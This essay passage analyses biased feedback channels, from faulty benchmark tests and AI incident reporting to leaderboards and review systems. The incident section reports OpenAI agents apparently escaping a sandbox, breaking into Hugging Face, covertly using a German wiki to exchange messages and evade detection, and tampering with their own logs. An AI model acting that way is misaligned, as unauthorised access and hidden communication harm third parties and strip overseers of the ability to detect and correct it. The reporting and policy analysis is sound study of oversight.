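The same faulty tests can overstate a weak model's accuracy and understate a strong one's. Suppose they reject 10% of correct solutions and accept 20% of wrong ones. By the pass-rate formula, a model that is right 40% of the time scores 48%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 76%. Adding tasks of the same kind would reduce the sampling noise that Xu and colleagues measured, but not this error.

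Over-strict tests give an advantage to a model that has seen the solutions, as GPT-5.2's results illustrate. It solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an "edit_only" setting that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning included, from memory, the version of the software that had introduced it.

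## Safety incident reports when the reporter bears the cost

A benchmark tests a model on tasks chosen in advance. Other failures happen during training, testing or use, and the public learns of them only if somebody notices and reports them. The company or employee best placed to do so often has the most to lose by reporting.

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system causes harm, for example by disrupting another company's computers. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. A *serious incident* is one grave enough to meet a threshold set by a law or a company's own policy. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that runs a public monitor of AI incidents, separates incidents from *hazards*, where harm is plausible but hasn't happened. Its monitor classed OpenAI's warning about its own future models as a hazard (*OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks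 from Next-Gen AI Models*, 2025). Near misses are worth recording because the same weakness may cause harm next time, but there is no victim to complain about them.

### Who pays for a report

A developer that reports an incident invites investigations, lawsuits and bad press. Most of the benefit goes to the public and to rival developers, who can fix the same weakness in their own systems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that California's attorney general then announced an investigation and members of Congress demanded records. A developer that kept a similar event quiet would have faced neither. At the time, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models had escaped containment. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models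 Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out that other developers' silence didn't mean they had nothing to disclose, and Meta later publicised incidents of its own.

Suppose an incident costs a company $10 million in legal fees and lost business if the company reports it, and $30 million if someone else exposes it. If the chance of exposure is 20%, silence costs $6 million on average. A company that considers only its own costs will stay quiet unless the chance of exposure is above one in three. A $1 million fine for failing to report, the most that California's law allows per violation, would raise the average cost of silence only to $6.2 million.

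Employees who report safety incidents risk losing their jobs, and sometimes their shares in the company. Users risk less, but someone who reports a chatbot's harmful advice has to spend time writing the report and perhaps disclose an embarrassing conversation, mostly for the benefit of strangers.

People judge a developer's safety record by the number of reported incidents, so missing reports make the record look better than it is. The channel contains only bad news because nobody files a report about an uneventful day, and its bias depends on the share of incidents that people report.

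### What the count measures

An incident enters the record only if somebody detects it and then reports it:

reported count = true incidents × detection rate × reporting rate

The reporting rate here is the share of detected incidents that somebody reports. The table starts with invented figures for the first year and shows two possible versions of the second year.

| | First year | Second year, with less reporting | Second year, with better detection |
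|---|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 100 | 160 | 100 |
| Detection rate | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Reporting rate | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Reported incidents | 20 | 16 | 30 |

In the middle column, incidents rise by 60% while the reporting rate halves, so the number of reports falls by 20%. A reader would conclude that the system had become safer. In the last column, the number of reports rises by half because the developer has installed better monitoring, although the number of incidents hasn't changed. A rising count can mean more incidents, better detection or more candour, and readers can't tell which from the count alone.

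If the detection and reporting rates stayed fixed, the incident count would be too low, but its percentage changes would be correct. There is little reason to expect fixed rates for AI. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI searched millions of past training and test runs with improved methods, which raises the detection rate for old incidents. But Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning reveals much less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's did. If monitors rely on that reasoning, they might detect fewer incidents, even if every employee reports everything they find.

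Incident counts also depend on how much the agents are used. If agents do three times as many tasks and cause 60% more incidents, incidents per task fall by 47%. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the reader cares about the risk per task or the total harm.

### How much goes missing in medicine and aviation

To measure under-reporting, researchers need a second way of finding the same events. Medicine has several. In one, researchers search patients' records for signs of harm, then check whether anyone filed a report.

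*Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared reported side effects with estimates of how many had occurred. In the median study, 94% went unreported. Among the 19 studies that looked at specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85%, only slightly lower.

About one in 17 side effects gets reported, but multiplying a count of reports by 17 wouldn't give a reliable total, because the rate varies widely between studies. In the middle half of the studies, 82% to 98% of side effects went unreported, which corresponds to multipliers from about 6 to 50.

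Hospital errors are also underreported. Classen and colleagues (2011, *Health Affairs*) examined 795 patient records from three American hospitals. Their reviewers looked for "triggers", such as an antidote to an overdose, and investigated each one they found. The study's methods together identified 393 cases of harm, of which the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had recorded four.

Fear of blame explains only part of the underreporting. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department traced cases of harm to Medicare patients to the hospitals where they had happened, and estimated that the hospitals' reporting systems had missed 86% of them. Staff hadn't considered 62% of all the events reportable, and another 25% were of a kind they usually reported but hadn't this time. Protecting staff from punishment wouldn't have helped in the many cases where they didn't recognise what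 they had seen as an incident.

Pilots have little to fear from reporting a bird strike, since nobody blames them for it, but many strikes still went unreported. Richard Dolbeer compared the US aviation regulator's database of wildlife strikes with the logs that airlines and airports kept for themselves. He estimated that the database included about 20% of strikes at certified airports in the early 1990s and 39% from 2004 to 2008. With that increase in reporting, a constant number of strikes would have looked like a near doubling.

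None of these percentages can be applied to AI. Outsiders can review hospital records, and a bird strike leaves a mark on the aircraft, but the evidence of an agent's misbehaviour is usually in logs that only its developer holds.

### Public databases of AI incidents

Public databases avoid this problem by relying mainly on the news. The OECD's monitor collects press stories and uses AI to summarise and classify them. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, lets anyone submit an incident, but its editors work from published accounts.

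A count of incidents based on press reports includes only those that journalists learn about and choose to cover. Harm from a famous chatbot is more newsworthy than harm from a little-known system that screens benefit claims. A scandal can also raise the count by prompting reporters to look for similar cases. If an agent deletes files inside its developer's own network, the incident may never be counted.

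In September 2026 the monitor recorded a case in which OpenAI's agents had taken over DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming site, and used it to exchange messages. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) appeared on 4 September, the day the story broke, and dated the start of the takeover to May 2023, three years too early. Two days later, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combined the takeover with the attack on Hugging Face. A count of entries would have included the wiki takeover twice, and a plot of incidents by year would have put the first entry in the wrong year.

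The monitor also includes stories in which no AI system did anything, such as OECD's *OpenAI Employees Warn of Existential AI Risk and Demand Safety Oversight* (2024), about an open letter. It labels this story a potential future harm, so a careful user can filter it out, but a headline total that included such hazards would rise whenever people talked more about risk.

Press reports miss many incidents. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, documented dozens across all the major AI companies in its *Frontier Risk Report*, according to The Decoder. Comparing a list like this with press reports could in principle help estimate the total number of incidents. Suppose one list contains 40 incidents and another 30, with 12 on both. The first list includes 12 of the second's 30, or 40%, which suggests that its 40 incidents are 40% of a total of about 100. But this works only if the lists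 are independent. News stories often prompt companies to disclose incidents, and disclosures prompt news stories, so the overlap will be too large and the estimated total too small.

### From event to disclosure at OpenAI

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face case shows where time was lost between an event and its disclosure. All dates are in 2026.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
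| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an evaluation, which they allow to continue |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff find a serious compromise and take the affected system offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 8–13 July | Agents reach the internet and break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19 July | A further alert starts a new investigation at OpenAI |
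| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI disclosed the incident one day after it understood what had happened. That was 24 days after the alert on 27 June and eight weeks after the first observation in May. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of the agents' messages in early July, and it concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Like the hospital staff, its responders saw the event but did not recognise what kind of event it was.

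Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack on the company by an autonomous AI system. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the system was its own. By then OpenAI had little to gain from silence, because Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server.

The public learned of the wiki takeover on 4 September from independent researchers and Reuters, not from OpenAI. The researchers, who call themselves the Nightingale collective, said agents had used the site for roughly two months in the spring and made more than 15,000 edits. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, the Reuters report by Seetharaman and Satter, cited sources who said OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Unnamed employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet, and OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers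 had done so. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had asked the company whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said it had refused to answer.

OpenAI confirmed the takeover only after the Reuters story. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it said that it had considered the case similar to examples of misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developer intended) it had already published, and that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour. This is a reasonable point about a nearly abandoned website where nobody was hurt, but site owners would presumably want to know if someone else's agents had filled their site with messages.

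The two cases fit the incentives described earlier, because OpenAI spoke quickly when exposure was nearly certain and slowly when it was not. But two cases can't establish the motive, and the difference in severity would also explain the difference in speed.

Days later, on 9 September, Fortune (2026) reported that the Nightingale researchers had found more websites where agents had apparently acted without permission. A week after that, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary policy, with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) also described a new process for raising safety issues inside the company. The public count of OpenAI's incidents rose sharply in September, mostly because people were looking for old incidents and the company was publishing more of them.

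### What the law requires developers to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first US state law to require developers of *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models, to report safety incidents. It covers four kinds of *critical safety incident*:

- tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that causes death or injury
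- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The fourth kind doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or sooner if lives are in imminent danger. Members of the public can also file reports. When large developers assess the catastrophic risk from using their models internally, they must separately send a summary to the state.

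At a hearing in August 2026, a state official said that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold". Nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, which rules out the first three kinds of incident. The fourth is more arguable, because the agents had tampered with some of their own activity logs and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability, not deception of OpenAI. But the fourth also requires evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk. The official's answer suggests that the state's count will omit the most widely discussed AI incident of the year.

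New York and Illinois have passed similar laws with shorter deadlines.

| Rules | In force | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days from discovery |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | 72 hours from having grounds for a reasonable belief |
| EU code of practice | August 2025 | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 15 for other serious harm |

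*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* contrasts New York's 72-hour reporting deadline with California's 15 days. Both states require much the same information in a report. According to IRMI, New York requires the date, a short plain description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the reporting period in Illinois starts when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

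Shorter deadlines would not have sped up the Hugging Face disclosure if they ran from 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection, because OpenAI went public the next day. If they ran from 5 July, when staff found the serious compromise, a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 8 July, just as the agents were getting out, and a 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, after the attack was over. The event that triggers the deadline, and whether a near miss counts as one, therefore matter more here than the number of days. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that none of the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would have covered OpenAI's incidents.

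The Illinois law also requires annual outside audits of large developers starting in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must explain any departure from the law's requirements, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. An auditor could notice that a company failed to report an event, but only if the law required the company to report it.

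The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report *serious incidents* to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act's definition includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The deadlines in the table come from a code of practice that OpenAI has signed, under which the most severe cases must be reported within two days. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about the German wiki but wouldn't say when it arrived. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* argues that the case doesn't fit cleanly into any of the code's categories, so the European rules also have a gap when a model misbehaves without doing measurable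 harm.

Article 73 of the Act creates a separate duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. The European Commission wrote its draft guidance assuming that this duty would apply from August 2026. The EU has since postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027 and for those built into regulated products to August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

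The public would learn little even from a complete official count. California exempts individual incident reports from its public records law, and companies may redact trade secrets from the versions that legislators see, as CalMatters (2025) reported. The state will instead publish annual summaries, the first of which is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, so there are no official figures yet. Illinois will also publish aggregated information, leaving out trade secrets and anything that would compromise security, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains.

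A low number in California's first summary could mean few incidents, a high reporting threshold or poor compliance. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, lists getting the government enough information about serious incidents as a remaining task. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans in September, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November, the state released its next steps towards mandatory standards.

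### Employees who carry bad news

When a company has reasons to stay quiet, its employees may be the only people who can report an incident. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them for life from criticising the company or mentioning that the agreement existed. Employees who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned, which for many were worth more than the rest of their savings. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares. Within days of the report it dropped the terms and began releasing former employees from them.

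A threat like this can lower the reporting rate even if the company never carries it out. Its effect is also hard to see, since nobody can count the criticisms that former employees decided not to make. The following month, a group of current and former OpenAI employees asked for whistleblower protection in an open letter.

SB 53 now bars developers from punishing some employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. It covers employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who happens to find a problem in another team's logs may not be protected. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

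The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies two more limits. The danger has to involve harm on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion, and outside organisations that evaluate models get no protection from retaliation. An employee who wanted to report the wiki takeover would have had trouble arguing that it came near that scale. This part of the law might not have protected them even if they were right to worry about what the takeover implied for later models.

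In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

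Outsiders don't have the evidence to decide who is right. A company can have legitimate secrets, and an employee can mishandle them while raising a real concern. But the effect on colleagues doesn't depend entirely on who is right. Someone deciding whether to tell an evaluator about an incident now knows that people have lost their jobs in a dispute over such contacts, and may not know exactly which contacts are allowed.

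### Evaluators who depend on access

A company can decline to invite outside evaluators back. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Fortune that METR's access to OpenAI was "entirely at OpenAI's discretion" and that groups like METR have to consider how much scrutiny they can apply without losing access.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how such an arrangement can limit an investigation. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. According to Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they studied the period 7–13 July, which OpenAI had defined. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. In the full report, they state that OpenAI redacted nothing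 important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

The redactions therefore mattered less than the scope. In the formula, a redaction lowers the reporting rate, because the evaluator has found something and can't publish it, while a narrow scope lowers the detection rate. A narrow scope is also harder to notice from outside, because an evaluator can report completely and candidly on one week in July without covering what happened in May. Senator Richard Blumenthal raised the reported limits on auditing in a September letter to OpenAI. He also complained that the company's newest model was harder to audit.

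Both companies have since given evaluators a more permanent role. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR employees would have access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). These organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

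These terms give evaluators more freedom than METR had in August, particularly at Anthropic, where they should be able to find problems nobody asked them to look for. The companies still choose whom to admit, and an evaluator who publishes something damaging has no guarantee that the company will renew the arrangement.

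## When one-sided feedback does not push the average up

The argument so far assumes that unfavourable judgments go missing. If favourable judgments go missing instead, the aggregate is too low. This can happen even if everyone reports their judgments, because people stop trying things that have disappointed them.

### Dropping an option after one bad result

Suppose a tester tries 400 options that each score 1 or 0 with equal probability, so every option's true average is 0.5. The tester drops any option that scores 0 on its first trial and gives the rest a second trial. About 200 options score 0 and keep that average. Of the roughly 200 that score 1, about half score 1 again and average 1, while the rest score 0 and average 0.5. The mean of the 400 recorded averages is about 0.375. It is below 0.5 because only options that scored 1 are retested, so a second trial can lower an option's average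 but never raise it.

The individual scores are not biased. Exactly half of the tester's 600 trials succeeded. The bias appears when each option's average gets equal weight, because every option with only one trial has an average of 0.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that this happens under a wide range of procedures. They require that a better record never makes an option less likely to get the next trial, and that when an option is passed over, its record doesn't affect which of the others gets the trial. If an option's number of trials depends on its results, its average is then too low in expectation. In their smallest example, a tester tries two options once each and gives a third trial to whichever did better. If both are fair coins, each has an expected average of 0.4375 rather than 0.5.

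Nie and colleagues simulated a tester who always picks the option with the best average so far. The bias remained after 1,000 rounds because the tester had abandoned some options after a few bad results. It almost vanished in long runs when the tester picked an option at random one time in ten.

Psychologists and economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided even cold ones. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, argue that it can make people and organisations look averse to risk and novelty when they are only repeating what has worked. Learning more slowly reduces the bias but also means persisting longer with options that really are bad.

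Sampling an option less after poor results, without avoiding it completely, can be enough to bias a learner's estimate downward. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who observes two payoffs from an option whose true average is zero. The learner takes ten more observations if the first two average above zero, and only one more if they don't. A first average of +1 shrinks to an expected value of about +0.17, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to −0.67. If payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, the expected final average is −0.14, and the final average is negative 59% of the time.

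The bias is upward if bad results get the extra trials. In the coin example, retesting only the options that scored 0 gives a mean of 0.625. A developer would produce this bias by rerunning an evaluation whenever a model scores badly, suspecting that something broke, but accepting good scores the first time.

Learners who allow for how little they have seen can remove the average error, as Diamond and Verrecchia's traders do when they discount for missing bad news. But Denrell proves, for normally distributed payoffs and expectations, that most such learners are still too pessimistic when good early results lead to more sampling. Their errors average to zero because a minority are too optimistic by a wider margin.

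### Why the winner can still score too high

In the example with two fair coins and three trials, the expected recorded average is 0.4375 for each coin but 0.6875 for whichever coin has the higher average. Compared with the true rate of 0.5, the recorded average would be too low on average for a coin picked in advance and too high for the winner.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, therefore call the message of Nie and colleagues' paper misleading for practitioners, who usually care about the options that did best. Giving more trials to options that do well pushes averages down, but stopping once the results look good and choosing the best performer both push the reported average up, so the net bias can be positive or negative. lil'UCB, an algorithm for finding the best option, does all three, and they prove that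 its winner's average is always biased upward.

For an option picked in advance, they give an exact formula:

bias = − (covariance of the option's average and its number of trials) / (expected number of trials)

In the 400-option example, the covariance is 0.1875 and the expected number of trials is 1.5, which gives −0.1875/1.5 = −0.125, the gap between 0.375 and 0.5.

### Leaderboards that retire low-rated models

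A leaderboard that drops weak models and keeps testing strong ones follows the same pattern as the tester. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, says that Arena may retire a model if, for example, several developers offer cheaper models with higher Arena scores. It also mentions sampling new and leading models more often. In a 2025 study, Singh and colleagues counted 47 models that Arena had officially retired and another 205 that it had almost stopped sampling without announcing it.

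The resulting bias is probably small. Suppose Arena retires every model that scores below some cutoff after 3,000 votes, when the standard error is 6.3 points, and collects another 27,000 votes on the rest. A model whose true score is exactly at the cutoff has an even chance of scoring below it and being retired with a score about 5 points too low. Otherwise, its score starts about 5 points too high, but the new votes cut that error to half a point. The average error across both cases is −2.3 points, and it is smaller for models far from the cutoff, because chance is less likely to determine whether they are retired. Since only gaps between Arena scores matter, a retired model whose score is 5 points too low also makes the remaining models look 5 points further ahead of it.

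Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, another version of the policy, says that Arena reweights votes so that scores stay unbiased whatever sampling probabilities it uses. Reweighting can correct for uneven sampling by giving more weight to votes from rarely sampled pairings, but it can't supply the votes that a retired model never received.

Changes in what users ask may matter more than luck. Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that Arena retired in 2023 keeps a score based mostly on English prompts, which is too low for today's mix if the model was good at other languages and too high if it was bad at them. In a simulation with four invented models and two kinds of task, retiring one model before the mix of tasks changed put all four in the wrong order. LMArena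 promised in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* to mark retired models explicitly, which would at least show readers which scores are out of date.

### Channels built for complaints

A bug tracker or a complaints line records problems but not praise, and the direction of the resulting error depends on how people use the complaints. Suppose 1,000 of a company's 100,000 customers have a bad experience and 50 of them complain. Fifty is far too low a count of bad experiences, but a manager who reads those complaints and hears nothing from the other customers may think the service is much worse than it is.

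When a channel accepts both kinds of judgment but attracts mostly complaints, the reporting-rate formula implies a downward bias. If 95% of customers are satisfied, but only 1% of them write in compared with 20% of dissatisfied customers, only 49% of the messages are favourable.

The judgments people share vary with the subject. Zhu and colleagues cite one study that found people tend to talk about pleasant things online, and another that found they share negative news articles more. What people share may also depend on what everyone else thinks. According to *Are Minority Opinions Shared Less?*, several lines of research have found that people share majority opinions more readily than minority ones. If buyers in the majority report their opinions at twice the rate of those in the minority, 82% of reports will be positive for a product that satisfies 70% of its buyers, and 18% will be positive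 for one that satisfies 30%.

Complaints can even raise an average if they lead to corrections. Suppose an examiner marks 50 exam papers 5 points too high and another 50 papers 5 points too low, so the average is right. Only the undermarked students have a reason to appeal. If half of them appeal and get the correct mark, the class average ends up 1.25 points too high. Benchmarks have the same problem if developers look for faults only in the tasks their models fail, since they will find over-strict tests and miss lenient ones.

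### Early bad ratings that end custom

A bad rating can keep away the customers who would have corrected it. Fadil and Soloff (2015), in *Cascades & Rating Games*, simulate this for a restaurant that a share α of the population would enjoy. Each potential customer has a hunch about whether they will like it, and the hunch is right with probability ρ. They can also see the average of earlier ratings, which they treat as the restaurant's true quality even if it comes from a single review. Everyone who visits leaves an honest rating.

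If the average is above ρ, everyone goes, whatever their hunch. If it is below 1 − ρ, nobody goes, so the rating never changes again, which Fadil and Soloff call "business death". In between, people follow their hunches, as does the first customer, who has no ratings to consult.

Suppose 60% of people would enjoy the restaurant and hunches are right 80% of the time. One in seven first customers will dislike it, because a good hunch is sometimes wrong. When that happens, the bad review puts the restaurant's average at zero, and it never gets another customer. Most of the other restaurants keep getting customers, and their ratings settle near 80%, well above the true 60%, because most people who would dislike the food stay away. In this case, the average across all the restaurants is still too high, even including those that stopped getting customers.

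When hunches were little better than guesses, more restaurants lost all their customers early, and the average bias was strongly negative for middling ones. Fadil and Soloff then let half of all customers ignore the ratings. This almost eliminated the bias when hunches were right less than 75% of the time, because no restaurant lost all its customers. With more accurate hunches, ratings stayed too high, especially for restaurants that few people would enjoy.

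The model is useful for showing when the sign changes, but real diners are unlikely to treat one bad review as conclusive. Le Mens, Kovacs and colleagues (2023) describe a milder version, which they call a "Collective Hot Stove Effect". Items with low ratings attract fewer new ratings, so later ratings correct overestimates more often than underestimates. They tested the assumptions and predictions of this account on more than 160 million ratings from Amazon, Yelp, Goodreads and Weedmaps, a cannabis site.

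Early negative votes don't always lower the final rating, though. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Problem With Online Ratings* describes an experiment that added a single up or down vote to randomly chosen online comments. The extra up votes raised the comments' final ratings by 25%. The extra down votes led some readers to vote down too, but more readers voted the comments back up, which cancelled the effect. One reason may be that reading a comment takes almost no effort, whereas a diner who distrusts a restaurant's rating has to pay for a meal to correct it.

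### Complaints from people with high scores

The conference authors studied in *Survivors, Complainers, and Borderliners* are a mixed case. Many of them posted their review scores to complain, but the posted scores were still too high on average. Zhu and colleagues read discussion threads by hand and collected about 1,260 authors' reports of their own submissions to five conferences with public score distributions. Two were editions of ICLR, and the other three used ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing system for research on language processing. Posted scores averaged 0.61 points above those of all submissions at ICLR, which uses a scale from 1 to 10, and 0.49 points above at the other three, which use a scale from 1 to 5.

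Three groups of authors contributed to the gap.

- Survivors had their papers accepted. At ICLR, the average score they posted was close to the middle of the range for all accepted papers, so they raised the overall average by being overrepresented, not by having unusually high scores.
- Complainers had papers rejected despite high scores. Among Reddit posts about ICLR 2025, the rejected papers had a slightly higher average score (6.53) than the accepted ones (6.45).
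- Borderliners posted their scores without reporting a decision, often to ask about their chances. Their scores clustered near the acceptance threshold. These conferences reject most papers, so a borderline score is above the median, and this group raised the average too.

An angry post therefore raises the average score if its author's score is above the true average. Whether posts from worried authors with borderline scores raise or lower the average depends on the acceptance rate. At a conference that accepted 80% of papers, borderline scores would be below the median, so their posts would probably lower the average.

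The score gaps are well established, but the motives are less certain because Zhu and colleagues infer them from the pattern of scores and reading posts.

### Four questions to ask about an aggregate

1. Which judgments are missing? If they are less favourable on average than the recorded ones, the aggregate is too high, and if they are more favourable, it is too low. Whether the people who do report sound pleased or angry doesn't settle this.
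2. At what stage do they go missing? Nobody may ever form the judgment, as when customers avoid a restaurant. People may form it and keep quiet, like eBay's disappointed buyers, or somebody may record it and not publish it, like the scores of private variants.
3. Do readers correct for what is missing? If they know roughly how much is missing and why, the published figure can be wrong without misleading them.
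4. Does anyone optimise against the result? If so, a level bias can turn into drift.

These questions also separate one-sided feedback from four related ideas.

- Publication bias is the special case in which the missing reports are finished studies that researchers or journals held back because of their results.
- Survivorship bias arises when the failures themselves drop out of the group being measured, so the average is too high even if the record includes every judgment about those that remain.
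- Goodhart's law says that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it, which can happen even if the channel is symmetric and no judgment is missing.
- The unilateralist's curse is that when any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides whether the group acts, so it acts too often even if the members' estimates are right on average.

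## Designing channels that carry criticism as easily as praise

A feedback channel is symmetric when satisfied and dissatisfied people are equally likely to report, even if that produces unequal numbers of good and bad reports. If 95% of buyers are satisfied and all are equally likely to report, about 95% of the reports should be favourable. A site that published equal numbers of positive and critical reviews would show 50% favourable both for that product and for one that satisfies only 60% of buyers.

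A remedy has to bring the reporting rates of satisfied and dissatisfied people closer together or keep the gap between them from biasing the results. Collecting more feedback doesn't necessarily do either. In the shop example, where 10% of satisfied buyers and 2% of dissatisfied ones report, a reminder email that doubled both rates would bring in twice as many reports, but 88% of them would still be positive when only 60% of buyers are satisfied.

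| Remedy | How it works | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Make criticism cheaper | Removes a reason for keeping quiet | People have other reasons |
| Make disclosure compulsory | Settles what to publish before anyone sees the result | Testing moves to where the rule doesn't apply |
| Pay for bad news | Rewards critics for their trouble | The reward attracts false reports |
| Ask instead of waiting | Picks at random whom to ask | Some people don't answer |
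| Correct afterwards | Gives more weight to the judgments people under-report | The reports don't reveal the right weights |

### Protecting people who complain

Airbnb's hosts and guests review each other. Until July 2014, each review appeared as soon as its author submitted it, so a guest who complained first risked a hostile reply. Airbnb then began hiding reviews until both people had written one or 14 days had passed, as *More Reviews May Not Help* (2021) describes.

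*Tit for Tat?* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020) reports an experiment that compared the two systems. With hidden reviews, guests wrote reviews containing negative text 12% more often, and hosts did so 17% more often. Guests also gave 31% fewer one-star ratings, because they could no longer punish a host for a bad review. The average rating from guests fell by only 0.25%, or about a hundredth of a star, but it is a poor measure of success because extra honest complaints lowered it while the loss of vengeful ones raised it. Still, if fear of retaliation had been the main reason guests withheld criticism, removing it should have increased their written criticism by much more than 12%.

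A chatbot can't retaliate against a user by leaving a bad review, so hiding reviews has no obvious use there. Retaliation is a bigger problem for employees and outside evaluators who criticise an AI company.

Private ratings protect both the rater and the person rated. On the freelance marketplace that Filippas and colleagues studied, employers were candid in private, but the scores they gave began to rise once the platform published the averages. A platform can use private ratings for its own decisions, such as which freelancers to recommend, but it risks losing that candour if it shows them to customers. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give chatbots are already private in this sense.

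US aviation gives some immunity to people who report their own mistakes. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for the US aviation regulator, the FAA, since 1976. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude can report it to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the report. The FAA does not use these reports for enforcement, except when they involve accidents or crimes. If it learns of the violation in another way, it still records the violation but waives the fine or suspension. To qualify for the waiver, the pilot must have acted inadvertently, filed the report within ten days and had no violation in the previous five years.

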